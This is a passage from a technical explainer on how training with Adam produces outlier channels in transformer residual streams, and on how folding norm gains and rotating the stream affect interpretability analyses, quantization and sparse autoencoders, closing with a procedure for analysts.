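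The choice of channel also appears arbitrary. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of the open language model Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed. The three largest sink channels were different in every run. In one run they followed over time, the ranking of the top three settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

Adam then helps to keep these channels large. For the weights $w$ that write to a channel, with gradient $g$, McClendon and colleagues calculate

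$$G = -\frac{w^\top g}{\|w\|^2},$$

the rate at which the loss pushes the weights to grow. Under plain gradient descent, a channel can resist weight decay only if $G$ exceeds the decay coefficient, which is 0.01 for Pythia. The measured value was about 0.0001. After Adam's division by each weight's typical gradient, the push exceeded 0.01 for the large channels but was close to zero for random ones.

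LayerScale could matter here because the product $w^\top g$ is also the gradient of a LayerScale factor on that row. Adam would turn even a weak gradient into nearly full-sized steps of the factor, as long as its sign was consistent. A channel's usefulness to the network could produce such a gradient, and the factor could concentrate the resulting change in that channel. None of these experiments used LayerScale, so this remains a prediction.

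### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

If the large direction's size depended on its function, and Adam only aligned it with a channel, a network trained without Adam should still have a large direction, but not along a channel. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) provides a test using three-layer transformers trained on artificial text. Most characters in the text follow fixed letter-pair frequencies, but certain trigger characters are followed by a copy of the character before them. Attention sinks formed with both Adam and gradient descent, but the first token's vector grew steadily longer with Adam and did not become unusually long with gradient descent.

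A vector's length doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so the large component had not just moved to another direction. At least in this task, Adam affected the component's size as well as its orientation, and attention heads could form sinks without the large component. But the task is simple and may not need rescaling, and the measurement covers the first token, not residual sinks.

In the language models of Kaul and colleagues, the largest activation was 432 with Adam and a single gain. If a component of that size were spread along a random direction in 768 channels, its largest value would be about 50. OrthoAdam's largest value was 44, so by this rough estimate a large component could still be present without showing up in kurtosis. Gradient descent with momentum gave a largest value of only 18, which suggests that the component itself was smaller.

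The function of large activations doesn't fully determine their size either. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.4. The two explanations are therefore compatible only in a looser form, in which rescaling gives large values a use but the optimizer's settings strongly affect how large they become.

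### Directions that depend on the prediction

A special direction can also change with the text, unlike the fixed channels that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2023. On the forum LessWrong, Guda summarizes a 2026 preprint that describes the residual stream relative to the unembedding vector of whichever token the model predicts. This reference direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the stream varies most between prompts.

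That angle is less surprising than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. In a more informative test, Guda removed the prediction direction and scrambled the few remaining directions with the most variation. The generated text changed after about one token on average, compared with about 23 for a random set of directions. But scrambling high-variance directions also changes the stream more, so the result may reflect the size of the disturbance. The work is exploratory and doesn't address why particular channels become outliers.

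## What folding preserves and what it hides from an analyst

According to premise 5, folding a scaling factor away does not remove a privileged basis that training has produced. For the residual stream, this follows from the algebra, because folding leaves every activation unchanged. For weights, it depends on the statistic. Folding can remove outliers from a weight matrix or create them, so two analysts can reach opposite conclusions about the same network if one measures the folded weights and the other measures the unfolded weights.

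### Why interpretability tools fold norm gains

TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, used to fold norm gains by default when loading a model. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loading method that keeps the original weights and folds only on request.

*Further comments*, a file in the project's code, gives the reason for folding. Multiplying an earlier layer's writing matrix by a later layer's reading matrix should show how strongly the earlier layer feeds the later one, but the product of the stored matrices leaves out the norm gain between them unless that gain has been folded in.

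Suppose one row of a reading matrix is (5, 0.05) and the gains in front of it are (0.1, 10). From the stored weights alone, the row appears to read the first channel 100 times as strongly as the second. Folding in the gains gives (5 × 0.1, 0.05 × 10) = (0.5, 0.5), so the row reads both channels equally.

*Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) derives the general form. If head $i$ writes to the stream through $W_i^O$ and a later head $j$ reads it through $W_j$, the connection between them is

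$$\bar C_{ij} = W_i^O\left(I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_j.$$

Vectors are rows here, so the signal passes from left to right. The bracketed term is LayerNorm's mean subtraction over $D$ channels, and $\gamma$ holds the gains. The actual contribution is this fixed matrix times a positive number $\lambda(x)$, which comes from the division by the vector's size. This number varies with the input but is the same for every head that writes to the stream.

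Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows how much folded weights can reveal. Wang folded the gains of seven language models and computed, for every part that writes with a matrix $W$ and every later part that reads with a matrix $R$,

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the two parts had random orientations relative to each other, the average of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$ in a stream with $d$ channels. In trained models, 70% to 89% of the pairs of attention heads were far from this level, some above it and some below. In randomly initialized models, only 2% to 3% were beyond the cutoff on either side.

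The map used no text, but it revealed parts with a known function. One group of strongly connected heads contained all five induction heads, which let a model repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. Removing the group reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%.

Leaving out a scaling factor can cause large errors. The OLMo-3 language model, like Gemma-2, normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) first split this output into contributions from single heads without accounting for the normalization, and the reconstruction was 3.05 instead of 1. Including the normalization's gain and division brought it to 0.9999. This correction has to be computed separately for each token because no fixed matrix can absorb the normalization. The main causal experiment, which swapped activations between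 runs of the model, gave identical results with or without the correction.

### Compression by folding and then rotating

The compression methods SliceGPT and QuaRot fold the gains and then rotate the whole stream, which shows in practice that the output does not depend on the stream's axes.

SliceGPT rotates a model's activations without changing its output, then deletes the directions with the smallest activations, so the result only approximates the original model. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B this way, and the model kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

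*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* keeps the rotation but chooses directions using both the size of the activations along them and how much a disturbance there would change the model's predictions. After a 30% cut to Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity was 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT and 11.8 for the full model. Activation size is therefore a poor guide to importance, which is also a reason not to equate outlier channels with important ones.

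*QuaRot* folds the gains $\alpha$ into the weights, then applies a random rotation $Q$ that spreads each channel over all the others. A key matrix $W_k$ becomes $Q^\top\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)W_k$. In the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, the values entering the MLP had clear outliers before this change and none after it. Quantizing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits raised perplexity by at most 0.47. *ConQuR* (2026) also folds the gains first but optimizes the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

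Weights have their own outliers, which also depend on the axes. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) uses the rotation that minimizes the sum of the weights' fourth powers. Since a rotation does not change the sum of squares, this amounts to lowering the weights' kurtosis. OptRot beat QuaRot's type of rotation when only the weights were quantized to 4 bits but did worse when the activations were too, so the best axes evidently differ between weights and activations.

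All these equivalences assume exact arithmetic. *SoloQ* (Lee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared two 4-bit versions of the same language models. One applied the gain and the rotation to the activations while the model ran, and the other folded both into the weights beforehand. The two would be equivalent in full precision.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit, not folded | 4-bit, folded |
|---|---|---|---|
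| Fast-dLLM v2 | 60.35 | 57.00 | 50.94 |
| LLaDA-Base | 58.95 | 57.74 | 55.96 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 69.23 | 67.82 | 67.18 |

Folding lowered Fast-dLLM v2's average benchmark score by six points because rounding the folded weights and activations produced larger errors. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of folding the gain, since the folded version also absorbs the rotation.

### What changes and what stays the same

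The next table assumes exact arithmetic. Its last column gives the further effect of rotating the stream once the factors are gone.

| Quantity | Folding a factor | Rotating the stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | same | same |
| Residual stream, with any outlier channels | same | outliers spread over many channels |
| Length of each stream vector | same | same |
| Vector that enters a reading matrix | changes if the factor is a norm gain | changes |
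| Length of a channel's row or column in a weight matrix | changes | changes |
| Angles between the directions that neurons read or write | change | same |
| Number of zero weights | same, unless a factor is zero | nearly all zeros disappear |
| Gradients of the weights | change | change |
| Further training with gradient descent | changes | same, apart from the rotation |
| Further training with Adam | changes | changes |

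Folding can drastically change the angles between weight rows. With gains of (0.1, 10), the rows (5, 0.05) and (5, −0.05) fold to (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The stored rows are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, while the folded rows are perpendicular. An analyst who compared only the stored rows would wrongly conclude that the two neurons respond to nearly the same feature of the input.

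Folding also changes the vector that enters the matrix. If the normalized vector is (1, 1), the unfolded network passes (0.1, 10) to the matrix, and an analyst who reads activations there finds an outlier. The folded network passes (1, 1) instead.

Besides folding, TransformerLens' standard processing subtracts the mean from the matrices that write to the stream, according to its *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. This step does change the stream, because each vector loses its average over the channels. In a stream of 1,000 channels with one value of 100 and zeros elsewhere, the outlier drops to 99.9 and the zeros become −0.1. Per-token kurtosis stays exactly the same because its formula already subtracts the mean, but counts of values above a fixed threshold can change slightly.

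The processing also centers the unembedding, which shifts all of a token's output scores by the same amount. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, this doesn't change the log probabilities. An analyst who checks a fold by comparing raw scores might therefore conclude that it failed.

### Different weights that fold to the same matrix

Folding also discards the separate sizes of the factors and the stored weights, which no later analysis can recover from the folded matrix. Suppose a layer has LayerScale factors of 0.01 and 1 for two channels, and the matching rows of its stored writing matrix have lengths 100 and 1. Both effective rows have length 1. Someone who looked only at the factors would think the layer barely writes to the first channel, and someone who looked only at the stored rows would think it writes mostly there. The folded matrix correctly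 shows that the layer writes equally to both.

But the folded matrix would be the same if both factors had been 1 and both stored rows had length 1. An analyst could recover each factor and stored row only under ideal conditions, namely gradient flow without weight decay. Training would then conserve $\lambda^2 - \|w\|^2$, so its starting value and the length of the folded row would together determine both parts. Adam and weight decay break this conservation.

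The lost information affects further training. For gradient descent, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* gives a general formula for how the way a network stores its weights influences their motion:

$$K = D\rho\,\Lambda\,D\rho^\top.$$

Here $\rho$ is the rule that turns stored numbers into effective weights, $D\rho$ is its matrix of derivatives, and $\Lambda$ contains the learning rates. The effective weights move along $-K$ times their gradient. When all learning rates are 1, $K$ is $\lambda^2 I + ww^\top$ for a LayerScale row, as derived earlier, and the identity for a folded row.

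Before folding, the first row in the example would change its length at a speed of about 10,000 and turn in a new direction at a speed of 0.0001. For the second row, those speeds would be 2 and 1. After folding, all four speeds are 1, so the two rows, which have equal length, train alike.

Adam reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. Take the row (5, 0.05) with gains (0.1, 10) again, and suppose that Adam's learning rate is 0.001, the gains feed only this row, and the loss falls if either effective weight grows. Adam's first step raises each stored number by 0.001. The effective weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.505, 0.510), while the folded row goes to (0.501, 0.501). The unfolded weights move about five and ten times as far.

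*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) moves the gains into the next matrix before training and notes that this affects training in the same way as removing them. Other folds preserve training. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) folds LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the preceding matrix so that the new model matches the original both in training and in use. This fold does not merge two trained parameters into one, because mean subtraction is a fixed operation with no learned parameters.

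### Which conclusions folding supports

The file *further comments* says it never makes sense to treat a norm gain and the matrix behind it as separate objects. This is right for questions about the function the trained network computes. Which head feeds which, how strongly a neuron responds to a direction and how much a layer adds to an output score all depend only on the product of the gain and the matrix. Unfolded weights can mislead here, since gains of 0.1 and 10 look like evidence of a special channel even when the product weights both channels equally.

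An analyst who folds the factor away can conclude that it adds nothing to what the finished network can compute. It does not follow that no channel is special, or that the factor had no influence on which channels became special. Folding leaves outlier channels in the stream where they were. Rotating the stream removes them, but the original network still had them. QuaRot's rotation would be of little use if the trained channels were no different from random directions. The finished model that Elhage and colleagues rotated worked about as well in other axes, even though it had outlier channels.

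The distinction also holds for networks deliberately designed around their channels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains transformers with mostly zero weights so that their circuits are easier to follow. These models use RMSNorm, partly because its gains fold into the next matrix without changing the number of nonzero weights. A rotation would also preserve the model's outputs, but it would fill in nearly all the zeros. The kurtosis of the activations also rises as the weights become sparser. Both facts show that the channels are special, which can't be determined from the outputs.

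Folded matrices can also understate a channel's role in the trained network. Qiu and colleagues found a gain of 0.004 on channel 304, and folding it into the next matrix makes that channel's weights there 250 times smaller. The folded matrix correctly shows that the layer hardly uses this channel's value, but it doesn't show that the channel shrinks all the others, because that effect is part of $\lambda(x)$.

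For most questions, *further comments* recommends treating $\lambda(x)$ as a constant, but it warns against this when the circuit under study makes up a good fraction of the stream vector's length, as an outlier channel often does.

### Sparse autoencoders depend on scale

Many analysts study activations with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large dictionary. Folding a norm gain does not affect an autoencoder trained on the residual stream, which stays the same, but it does affect one trained on the vectors that enter a reading matrix. If two channels have gains of 0.1 and 10 before folding, the squared-error training loss weights an error in the second normalized channel 10,000 times as heavily as an equal error in the first. After folding, it weights both equally.

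*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much scale can distort sparse autoencoder results. In the middle layers of ten language models, massive activations placed 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

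The dominant direction also made the dictionaries unreliable. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match when the dictionary was trained a second time, because each run reconstructed the dominant direction from different features. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that matched to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

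Rescaling the activations changed the evaluation of a single dictionary, a GPT-2 autoencoder released by OpenAI. In the original activations, its unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times its overall unexplained share. After each token's vector was centered and scaled to a standard size, the ratio was 1.03.

Whitening is a stronger form of rescaling that gives all directions equal variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. With whitening, the score for detecting a known concept from a single feature rose from 0.757 to 0.812, but reconstruction became slightly worse.

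A random rotation would not expose any of this, because rotating the activations and the dictionary together leaves every squared error unchanged and the dominant direction still dominant. Rotation tests can show whether a result depends on the axes, but not whether it depends on scale.

### A procedure for analysts

1. Keep the unfolded checkpoint, together with Adam's running averages if they are available. TransformerLens overwrites the weights in memory and can't undo the change, so an analyst who needs both forms should load the model twice.

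2. Check the fold by comparing log probabilities in high precision. For per-head contributions, also check that they add up to the layer's actual output. A ratio like the 3.05 for OLMo-3 means that the calculation has left out a normalization.

3. State which form each number comes from. "Column length of the key matrix" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether it includes the gain. For activations, say whether they come from the stream, from just after the division or from after the gain, and whether the software has subtracted the mean.

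4. Compare each statistic with its value after random rotation. For activations, fold the gains first, then rotate the whole stream several times and recompute the statistic. Kurtosis well above the rotated values indicates a privileged basis. For stored weights, rotate the matrix by itself, since no network has to run on the result. Some statistics can't detect a privileged basis at all because rotating the whole stream never changes them, such as vector lengths and Wang's $C$. Wang's baseline rotates one part relative to another, which tests whether the two are aligned with each other and not whether either is aligned with the channels.

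5. Resume training from the unfolded form. If only folded weights exist, treat further training as a new setup, with different effective learning rates for different channels. A difference between the two runs would then be evidence about how the network stores its weights, provided that the data, the optimizer settings and the starting function are the same.
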